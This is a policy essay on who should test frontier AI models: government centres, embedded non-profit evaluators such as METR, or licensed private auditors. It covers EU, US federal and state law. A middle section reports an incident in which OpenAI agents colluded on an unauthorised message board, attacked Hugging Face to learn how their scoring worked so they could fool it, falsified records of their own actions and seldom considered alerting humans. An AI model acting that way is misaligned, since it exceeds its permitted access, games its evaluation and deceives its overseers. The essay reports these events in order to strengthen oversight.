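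The European design has two gaps. It covers only models on the European market, so a company that keeps a model for its own staff in California, or sells it only in America, may never have to hand it over. Article 92 also doesn't require the AI Office to publish what an evaluation finds. If the office tested a model and kept the results to itself, outsiders would know as little about that test as they do about CAISI's recent ones.

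Before the rules were final, Soder and Oueslati (2025) argued in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* for more checks before release. They wanted the EU's code of practice to require outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a developer searched for four weeks and found nobody qualified. They pointed out that EU law already requires outside checks on syringes and boilers. They also argued that the requirement would help small firms, since a start-up building on a big company's model has little power to demand proof that the model works safely. Their plan relied mostly on private assessors, but it also urged the EU and its member states to explore building up government testers similar to AISI. That part of the plan still matters, because the AI Office can make little use of a right to inspect models unless it has people who know how to test them.

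### Three American bills

Some members of the US Congress have proposed something similar. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that developers of the most powerful models submit them to the Department of Energy before release, as Biometric Update reported in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In June 2026 a draft called the Great American AI Act would have given CAISI a legal basis and a director chosen by the Commerce Secretary, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Seven weeks later two of its backers introduced the parts on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act, which the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* called fast for Congress on any subject.

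By 4 December, three serious proposals were under consideration. The comparison below follows *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who backs it | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
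| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| How the government can stop a model | It can block a dangerous model | It can refuse the approval that every advanced model needs before release | The Commerce Secretary can block a release, and can issue emergency orders to halt a model |

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. Only the SAFE AI Act would have the government do the testing itself. Government evaluators would test models both before companies used them internally and before they released them, and models would have to meet government standards. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act may change the least in practice, since Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise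 how the Trump administration already handles releases.

The SAFE AI Act is also the slowest option. Its emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of its other provisions would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the evaluators might not start work until September 2028. Evaluators who spend years inside a company may also come to see its staff as colleagues, or the company as a future employer. The government would need to rotate them, as bank regulators often do with their examiners.

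The proposals give less attention to publication. In announcing the SAFE AI Act, its sponsors promise incident reporting and more transparency from developers, and the FRONTIER Act's full name includes "National Transparency" and "Reporting". But a developer can report everything to a regulator that publishes none of it. The SAFE announcement does not mention any duty on the government to publish its own test results. Such a duty might have kept CAISI's reports coming in 2026.

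The administration has been turning to private testers. Its new Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### Whether a government tester can stay independent

The obvious objection is that a government tester works for politicians. Officials can silence it, as they reportedly did with CAISI, or pressure it to reach a convenient answer. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argued that CAISI wasn't independent of industry either. CAISI relied on voluntary agreements with developers, called itself industry's "primary point of contact" in government, and mostly studied threats to national security rather than issues such as privacy.

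The complaint about narrowness applies less to AISI, which has studied chatbots that flatter their users, how AI persuades people, and whether AI informs or misleads voters. So a government tester can look beyond weapons and hacking if ministers let it, though they could also tell it to stop.

A Supreme Court ruling makes the problem harder to solve in the United States. For about 90 years, Congress could bar presidents from dismissing the heads of some agencies unless they had done something wrong. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court struck down that protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains that the president can now dismiss the heads of most independent regulators at will. Lawyers writing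 in The National Law Review expect many such agencies to keep their formal structure while taking more direction from the White House.

The ruling took no protection from CAISI, which was already part of the Commerce Department. But it probably prevents Congress from giving a new AI regulator the old protection against removal by the president. The CHRO Association, in *Supreme Court gives president free reign to shape federal agencies*, quotes Chief Justice Roberts's reasoning that "subordinates who exercise the President's power are subject to removal by him", so that he can answer to the people for what they do. Supporters of a government referee also rely on accountability to voters, but this conflicts with the independence they want, because a president who answers for the tester's decisions will expect to control the tester.

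One way around this might be to separate testing from enforcement. The older precedent assumed that the FTC exercised neither political nor executive power, which Roberts called "almost fictional", HR Dive reported. A body that only measured models and published the results would fit the precedent's description much better than the FTC did. Congress could try to protect its director from removal while leaving the power to block models with the Commerce Secretary. The courts might still reject this, but a president who wanted to release a dangerous model would at least have to do so with the test results public. The SAFE AI Act puts testing and blocking in the same department, which is faster but gives up this safeguard.

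In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. The ruling affects a regulator's authority more than its independence. If the Commerce Secretary blocked a model as unacceptably dangerous and the developer sued, the judge would decide what the law means without giving special weight to the Secretary's view, although the agency's test results would still count as evidence. This could help a reckless developer, but it could also stop a Secretary from twisting the law to punish a company that had annoyed the president. The CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources, expects courts to trust agencies even less now that the White House directs them more openly.

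Congress can reduce the uncertainty by writing precise rules. The original FRONTIER Act, for example, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A numerical threshold leaves judges little to interpret, but it can go out of date if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing, so Congress would have to give the regulator clear authority to change it.

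Supporters of government testing have several replies to the charge that officials can silence a tester, and the simplest is a legal duty to publish. A statute could require the centre to release each result within, say, 30 days, or to announce that it has withheld one and name the official who made the decision. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, an American government agency, offers a precedent by sharing the data from its own car crash tests with the public. Any such law would need a security exemption, though, and officials could apply it to almost everything. They could also avoid publishing bad news by testing less. Requiring the centre to list every model it has tested, and when, would make both tactics easier to spot.

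Fixed terms for directors are a weaker protection, at least in America. A five-year term means little if the president can end it at any time. It might make a dismissal more embarrassing, but CAISI's loss of a director within days in April suggests that embarrassment does little to prevent one. *Slaughter* has no force in Britain or the European Union, where legislators could still give a director real security.

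That is one reason to want several national testers. The American president cannot dismiss the head of AISI, and a British minister cannot edit a report by the EU's AI Office. The testers already work together to some extent. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release in 2024, and Kimi K3 in 2026. AISI also has agreements with Germany and Australia. If two centres test the same model separately and get very different results, at least one of them needs to explain its result. This only works if they keep some of their tests separate, because centres that share all their software and questions will make the same mistakes.

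National testers also have different blind spots. CAISI's published reports were mainly about Chinese models, and a government may go easier on companies it regards as national champions. Foreign testers have less reason to protect those companies, but the US government can ask American developers to deny those testers access before release, as it reportedly did with AISI in September. The EU is in a stronger position once a model is on sale in Europe, because a developer that obeyed a similar US request would risk an EU fine.

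## The case for non-profit evaluators working inside the companies

A company can admit outside testers on the day it signs an agreement, while a law requiring developers to admit them can take years to pass and longer to take effect. On 29 July 2026, OpenAI agreed terms with the non-profit evaluator METR, and three investigators started work at OpenAI's offices that evening.

They had come to study a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Earlier that month, OpenAI had been running agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym, and hundreds of the agents had attacked Hugging Face.

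Supporters of non-profit evaluators argue that specialists inside a company can find what governments lack the staff to find and what customers cannot see. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Nobody outside could have bought an account for it, and a government that tested models just before release would never have seen it either. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same argument about tests of finished models. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every agent it runs. (Apollo tests models for signs that they deceive their developers, and it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion.)

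An agreement can also secure more access than a demand without legal force. In a letter of 2 September to Anthropic's chief executive, the congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released the logs he had asked for after several cybersecurity incidents involving its models. A week earlier, METR had published an investigation based on about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI, each recording what one agent did and its unfiltered reasoning. These are different companies, but a company will probably show its logs more readily to people who agree to let it keep some of the contents secret, as METR had.

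### The terms at OpenAI

The terms appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a contractor for METR on the project, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. METR estimated that this use was worth about $400,000.

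OpenAI set the dates in scope, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the team read dated from 7 July or later. The agreement listed seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did they have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the exercise itself encourage the bad behaviour?

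OpenAI asked for the last of these. The other six resemble questions METR had proposed in an earlier post on how to investigate such incidents, so OpenAI did not simply choose easy questions. But the agreement left out three other questions from that post: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The team also had no remit to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, or its plans to prevent another one.

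The dates also excluded a lot. In a talk at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. METR could investigate neither. Its report is very informative about one week in July, but readers can't judge from it how unusual that week was.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. It removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. It also allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, down from over 100 in METR's private version, so METR paraphrased others. In return, METR could state at the top of the report whether the removals mattered, and it wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions.

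### What the return visits added

The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI handed over about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more when the team asked for a broader set. It had picked them by searching for signs of the intrusion, and the team could not tell how much the selection left out.

On the second visit, the investigators estimated how much of the relevant activity was missing from the transcripts. They drew 100 random messages from the board that the agents had used to communicate, found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15. They found three, and a more thorough search by OpenAI later found six. When OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages, the result suggested that the transcripts held only about 30% of the relevant activity.

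The team had offered to publish without more data if it could describe what was missing, and OpenAI at first preferred this because collecting everything would take much longer. After reading in a draft that most of the activity might be missing, OpenAI invited the team back for a third visit and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search like one the investigators had outlined. This time the team could identify the agent behind 99 of 100 random messages. METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. The sample alone does not quite establish that, since one miss in 100 is compatible with a true gap of nearly 5%, but the result is far better than 30%.

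This episode is perhaps the best argument for sending in specialists. A less expert visitor might have assumed that the first 285 transcripts contained all the relevant evidence. The right to describe the gap probably helped too, since OpenAI could expect the report to mention it if it wasn't filled.

### What the investigators found

OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents apart, but they sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 joined the attack. As noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* points out, earlier accounts came from the parties involved and lacked some of these figures. OpenAI published its own post-mortem on the same day as METR's report and based it partly on METR's work.

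METR could also explain why the agents had attacked. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to break into in the way the exercise required. Agents with impossible exercises began looking for ways to fool the program that scored them, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They were worried about a check on their methods that OpenAI had not included. Agents often recognised that the attack was out of bounds. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and the agent did not try to do so in any of them.

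Agents had also falsified parts of the record of their own actions in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases METR found were small tests, though it could not rule out better-hidden ones. The team did not learn until its third visit that these attempts had succeeded, so a report written after the two days originally planned would probably have missed this.

METR acknowledges weaknesses in the work. Its investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could read what the model had done, but could not rerun it under different conditions to see, for example, whether it would still have attacked if every exercise had been solvable. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data, although OpenAI granted several requests and nine of its researchers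 answered questions at some length.

There was also far too much to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that models process and generate. Two million tokens are roughly 1.5 million English words, which would take a person about 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. One full-time reader would need about 65 years to read 1,300 transcripts of that length.

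So the team gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had supplied about 5% of the agents in the incident. These analysts produced well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they read about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst's summary did not make the deception clear. METR did not catch Sol lying, but was not confident it would have noticed.

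Some findings depend on Sol's judgement more than others. The message count could be off by a few thousand without changing the conclusions. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is less certain, because it comes largely from asking a model to look for deception by models like itself. Having another developer's model read the transcripts too would have been a useful check. Sending them to a competitor would have alarmed OpenAI, but the team could perhaps have run an open-weight model on OpenAI's own computers.

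### The Frontier Risk Report

METR had already negotiated access to four companies that spring, before any comparable public failure. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might deliberately cause harm there. During the assessment, from 16 February to 16 March, each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their unfiltered reasoning. According to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, the companies also shared non-public information about the models' abilities and the measures for controlling them.

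These terms were better than OpenAI's in August in that METR could run the models it was writing about and look at four companies in the same month. But it had about the same control over publication. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public report, according to METR's announcement, reposted in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. A company can keep any secret from the public this way, just as it can by striking secrets out of a draft. METR again stated that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

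METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. About seven weeks after the report came out, OpenAI's agents set up the message board that led to the attack on Hugging Face. They don't quite fit the description, since OpenAI had started them itself, but they did organise a large project that nobody had authorised. METR showed good foresight for a month's work, but its warning did not prevent the attack, and METR had no power to make OpenAI act on it.

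### Amodei's proposal for resident evaluators

Both of these exercises ended after a few weeks. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a permanent arrangement in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and outsiders would need a way to check that they were. Each leading developer would therefore give a team of evaluators, such as METR's, continuing access like an employee's. The team would check that the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trained them. Amodei committed Anthropic to this at once, whatever its competitors did.

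Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the evaluators could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not redact a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom banking regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has close personal ties to Anthropic, too few staff, and only authority that Anthropic can revoke. The point about authority is the strongest, because banks can't remove the supervisors the state sends them. Anthropic can end METR's residence whenever it likes, though doing so would somewhat damage its reputation.

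Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, worries about auditors' daily contact with company staff. Auditors get a badge and a desk, he told Krywko, and go for drinks with the staff on Fridays, until the people they are supposed to criticise are almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

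An evaluator who becomes friendly with a company's staff may soften her findings, even without bribery or bad faith. Suppose she has had lunch for six months with the engineer who runs the company's monitoring system, and then discovers that the system has missed a third of the company's agents. She will probably still report it, but she may describe the fault more gently than a stranger would, or accept the engineer's promise to fix it by next month and leave it out of her reports until then.

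Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are no more use to them than none. He is right about that too, but the contact auditors need may also make them more lenient. The team at OpenAI had little time to become friendly with the staff in six days, but it also needed two return visits to find out how much it had been missing, and a resident team might have known where to look.

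Non-profits could reduce the danger by rotating staff, as government evaluators would also need to do, and by having colleagues who never enter the building read each draft. METR may be too small to do much of this. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the team that builds the model, and a handful of people cannot cover nearly that many roles at a large developer.

### What Anthropic has done since

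On 18 September Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture, not METR, as its first embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Accenture is a for-profit company and, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), a large customer of Anthropic.

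On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic had already signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six people, with company equipment and desks. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic could not veto the team's conclusions, while EconoTimes stressed that the company could still require some redactions.

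The first result, three weeks later, showed that both were right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

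Chiodo had told Krywko that a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That goes too far, since the conclusions did come out and Anthropic had no right to keep the redactions secret. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Edwards had predicted that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one", and she seems closer to being right. Anthropic's reason may be a good one, especially for a company that wants the whole industry to slow down, but any company would give the same reason for keeping secrets from competitors.

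The redactions matter more because METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers would lose little by taking METR's word that a model had plainly failed a test, but when specialists could reasonably disagree about what the evidence shows, outsiders need to see it to judge whether METR's interpretation is right. A second evaluator with access to the unredacted version would help, and so would more precise questions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or refute specific safety claims by the developer and report the outcome publicly. If a company claimed that its monitors check every action of every internal agent, for instance, the evaluators could publish a yes or no without revealing how the monitors work.

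METR had been working inside Anthropic for only three weeks when it said publicly, at the top of its report, that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence. A captured team is unlikely to have done that. But capture through friendship takes time, so the reports of late 2027 will be a better test of METR's independence.

### Whether work that depends on goodwill is independent

Critics of the OpenAI investigation question whether it was independent, since OpenAI could have ended it at any time. The answer differs for each of the five parts of independence.

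On payment, METR does fairly well. It took no fee from OpenAI, and the $400,000 of model use went into the investigation and not into salaries. (METR's staff have personal ties to AI companies, as it admits.)

A weakness of this arrangement is that the company picks the tester. OpenAI chose METR, with which it had already worked on the Frontier Risk Report, and could have invited a more lenient evaluator or none. It also decided that this incident deserved an outside investigation. If airlines chose which of their crashes outsiders investigated, even excellent reports on those crashes would be poor evidence of how safe flying was.

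The critics are most clearly right about access. OpenAI decided what the team saw, and METR needs companies to invite it back. METR acknowledges in a footnote that it was aware it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its substantive claims. Most testers in its position would feel the same pressure and fewer would admit it, but readers can't tell which sentences would have been harsher without that pressure.

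The terms on publication were better than critics usually admit. OpenAI could remove secrets and comment on tone and emphasis, and METR edited the report in response. But OpenAI could not prevent METR from describing the terms, and METR could tell readers whether the redactions had weakened its conclusions. Readers of HireVue's audit had no such assurance. The assessment at Anthropic had similar safeguards and still left readers with much less evidence, so a good rule on redactions is of limited help if a company redacts heavily.

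Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has to act on METR's findings. At OpenAI, METR also could not assess whether the planned fixes were adequate. A damaging report might embarrass a company into acting, but a company that expected one could decline the next investigation.

METR's findings about what happened in July therefore deserve a good deal of trust, particularly where it measured the gaps in its own data. But METR can't judge a dispute that a company would rather keep private, because the company can refuse it access. A legal right of access would fix this without requiring a government to hire all the specialists itself. The EU's AI Office already has such a right and can appoint outside experts to use it, and METR gives the office technical assistance.

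## The case for a licensed market of private auditors

A law that gives outsiders a right of access could also require AI companies to hire private auditors licensed by a state. Listed companies already pay private firms to check their accounts under public supervision.

Supporters of a licensed market expect it to grow faster than a government agency, which can hire only as fast as a legislature funds it. Brundage and colleagues expect a second-level audit to cost roughly $1 million. If a law required ten AI companies to buy one every year, auditors would earn about $10 million a year, as much as CAISI's whole budget, without a legislature having to approve the spending. Auditors could also offer engineers salaries closer to those at AI companies. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to recruit and retain such people, and to keep up with changes in the technology.

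A private profession might also survive a change of government. The American president can dismiss the heads of most regulators, but not a partner in an auditing firm, and if one state stopped requiring audits, the firm could keep working under another state's law. Brundage and colleagues add that private auditing prevents governments, which already regulate AI and use it for national security, from also controlling all the oversight. But a market that depends on state laws could disappear if Congress overrode them, and the Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of AI developers.

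### California's two acts

California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate expert auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). Applicants must submit their qualifications and the tests, measurements and methods they propose to use. SB 813 doesn't list what an IVO must check, so one might specialise in hacking and another in medical chatbots.

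The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements for IVOs, the criteria for judging applicants, and a procedure for suspending or removing IVOs that fall short. The agency must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The act sets no date for the first approval, which may well come later in 2028, although Stan reported that the agency must certify IVOs by 1 January.

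Developers don't have to hire an IVO, and those that do get less legal protection than an early version of the bill offered. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), that version created a "rebuttable presumption" that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. If a certified chatbot had told a user to take a lethal dose of a medicine and his family had sued, the court would have presumed that the company had been careful unless the family proved otherwise. Under the signed act, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. The company can show the jury its audit, and the family can argue that the audit missed the danger. This is fairer to the family, but it gives developers less reason to pay for an audit.

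The bill's provisions on standards also shrank. A California Assembly committee analysis describes a later version in which a new state commission would have written two sets of standards, a minimum based on California law and an advanced set for systems that substantially exceeded that minimum. The signed act omits the commission and both sets, and directs the agency to consider standards that other bodies have published.

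An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result, and the IVO must be free of the company's control. Every year it must report to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and any relevant changes to its governance or funding. But the act doesn't require it to publish what it finds about any model, so a hospital could learn how an IVO tests medical chatbots without learning which chatbots did badly.

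AB 1405, which covers a wider group of auditors, requires the same agency to open a public registry by 1 January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. A covered audit checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a journalist or academic who tests a chatbot for other reasons does not have to register.

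To register, an auditor must supply a business name, a list of the laws it audits under, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words and its standard procedures. The act doesn't require an exam or a check of the auditor's competence before the agency issues a number. Once registered, however, auditors must assign teams with the necessary skills, follow widely recognised standards where suitable ones exist, and keep their evidence for ten years.

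The act also bars auditors from checking their own work, and from assigning anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had an important role at the client in the matter under audit. The rule on auditors going to work for clients is weaker. An earlier version stopped auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the signed act only stops individuals from seeking one while they are working on the audit. An auditor could apply to the client as soon as the audit ends, and she might go easy on the client if she planned to do so.

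The auditor's report must describe any faults and anything the auditor could not examine. But the report goes to the client, and the act doesn't require the auditor or the client to publish it.

### Illinois and Virginia

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require audits of the leading developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. California and New York already required such companies to publish safety plans, but according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, neither law kept the compulsory audits that had been proposed.

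From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the Illinois act. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report, and to send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. A company that skips the audit risks a fine of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

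The Illinois Senate's version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor fairly generous access. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted copies of documents that the company has published only in redacted form. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, though the company may pay for the audit.

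But Illinois, which will require audits, has no register of auditors, and each company can choose any firm with "demonstrated competence", even one that no state has approved. California will approve auditors, but developers won't have to hire them. The two laws could work better together if Illinois companies hired auditors that California had designated, though California may not have designated any in time for the first Illinois audits.

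The Illinois audit also measures a company largely against its own promises. The act requires developers to write a framework that explains which abilities would make a model dangerous and what they would do about them, but the companies choose the thresholds. Suppose one company promises extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and another does so at 60%. If both release models that solve 40% without extra safeguards, an honest auditor would have to criticise the first company for breaking its promise and pass the second, even though the first set the more cautious threshold.

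Virginia has only commissioned a study. Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) asked for a report by 1 November on whether the state should have IVOs and whether it could license them. Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists a budget of $25,000 for the study, less than a tenth of the price of the cheapest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe. Fathom (2026), a group that campaigns for IVOs, called the act landmark legislation. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* predicts a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as planned.

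### How deep an audit should go

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, describes what auditors should examine in much more detail than any of these laws. It defines a frontier audit as one in which auditors use "deep, secure access" to non-public information to verify a developer's claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. The paper counts a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best.

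Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI or other products, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and one works for Fathom. They know testing well, but some of their employers could benefit if governments required more of it.

Much of the paper explains why having companies publish more isn't enough. Some facts should stay secret, since a full description of a safety filter would help people get round it. Others mean little to non-specialists. Published results can also mislead if the company leaves out test conditions or softens a bad finding, and readers can't tell when it has done so.

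The paper adds that a company as a whole may be dangerous even if every published statement about its model is true. It might publish excellent results for its main chatbot while its staff use a riskier version. It might connect the chatbot to email a month after testing it. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, for example when a model refuses to plan a burglary but will look up an address, a floor plan and the owner's holiday dates in separate requests. Or the company may protect its chatbot with filters but secure its weights poorly, so that a thief can run the model without the filters.

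Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine whole companies, and each of their four levels of assurance opens more of the company to the auditor:

| Level | Time | What auditors can see | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Answers and reasoning from several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Differences between the documents and what staff do; models the company has not mentioned |
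| 2. Moderate | Months or longer | Some of the model's internals; samples of logs and training data; decision records; staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples; deliberate fraud |
| 3. High | Several years | All models, including their weights; training data; any decision or relevant employee; continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
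| 4. Very high | Continuous | All of this, plus logs that reveal tampering, checks on the computer chips and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating |

The paper recommends the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January the authors thought the third level was very difficult at best and the fourth was infeasible, though they hoped early investment might make both possible in 2027. The fourth is meant for cases such as a treaty between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

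The Illinois access rules could support something like a second-level audit, but not a third-level one. At the third level, an oversight body receives the unredacted report and someone other than the company pays the auditor. Illinois requires the company to send officials a copy of the report, but lets it redact that copy and pay the auditor itself.

### What happened in New York City

New York City has required private audits of some AI hiring tools since July 2023, when it began enforcing Local Law 144. Employers may use these tools to screen candidates for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

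The auditor mainly calculates the impact ratio, which is the share of one group that the tool selects divided by the same share for the group it selects most often. If a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 40% / 50% = 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

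*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) studied how employers responded. Its 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers, much as job applicants would, for the documents the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers, less than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 may not have broken the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if it largely determines the decision, for instance because its score counts more than any other factor, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. A company whose recruiters look at the score alongside a CV may conclude that it needs no audit. Outsiders can't tell that company from one that is ignoring the law, which is what the researchers meant by "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, perhaps because most of the tools were fair or because employers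 with worse results decided that the law didn't apply to them.

The New York State Comptroller (2025) found in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* that the city was doing little to detect violations. In the law's first two years, the city department responsible for it received two complaints. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, three-quarters of the calls about hiring tools never reached the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one that seemed to be breaking the law. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. Relying on complaints was never likely to work well, because rejected applicants rarely know that software rejected them.

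Local Law 144 is an imperfect test of the licensed model, since the city never licensed the auditors. But licensing would not have made employers hire them. Illinois has avoided the main fault by using revenue and computing power to define which companies its law covers. Only a handful will qualify, so a missing report should be easy to notice. New York's law did have one advantage over Illinois's, because any competent auditor with the same data should get the same impact ratio, while two auditors could easily disagree about whether a developer has properly managed the risk of a cyberattack.

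### Standards and qualified auditors

A spokeswoman for the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because auditors had no objective standards to work to, according to Citizen Portal. She warned that a registry without them would "breed distrust". Her objection has some merit. The Transparency Coalition supports the acts, but says that the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one that NIST published in 2023. Companies can already be certified to an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, but it covers how an organisation manages its AI and sets no limit on a model's hacking ability.

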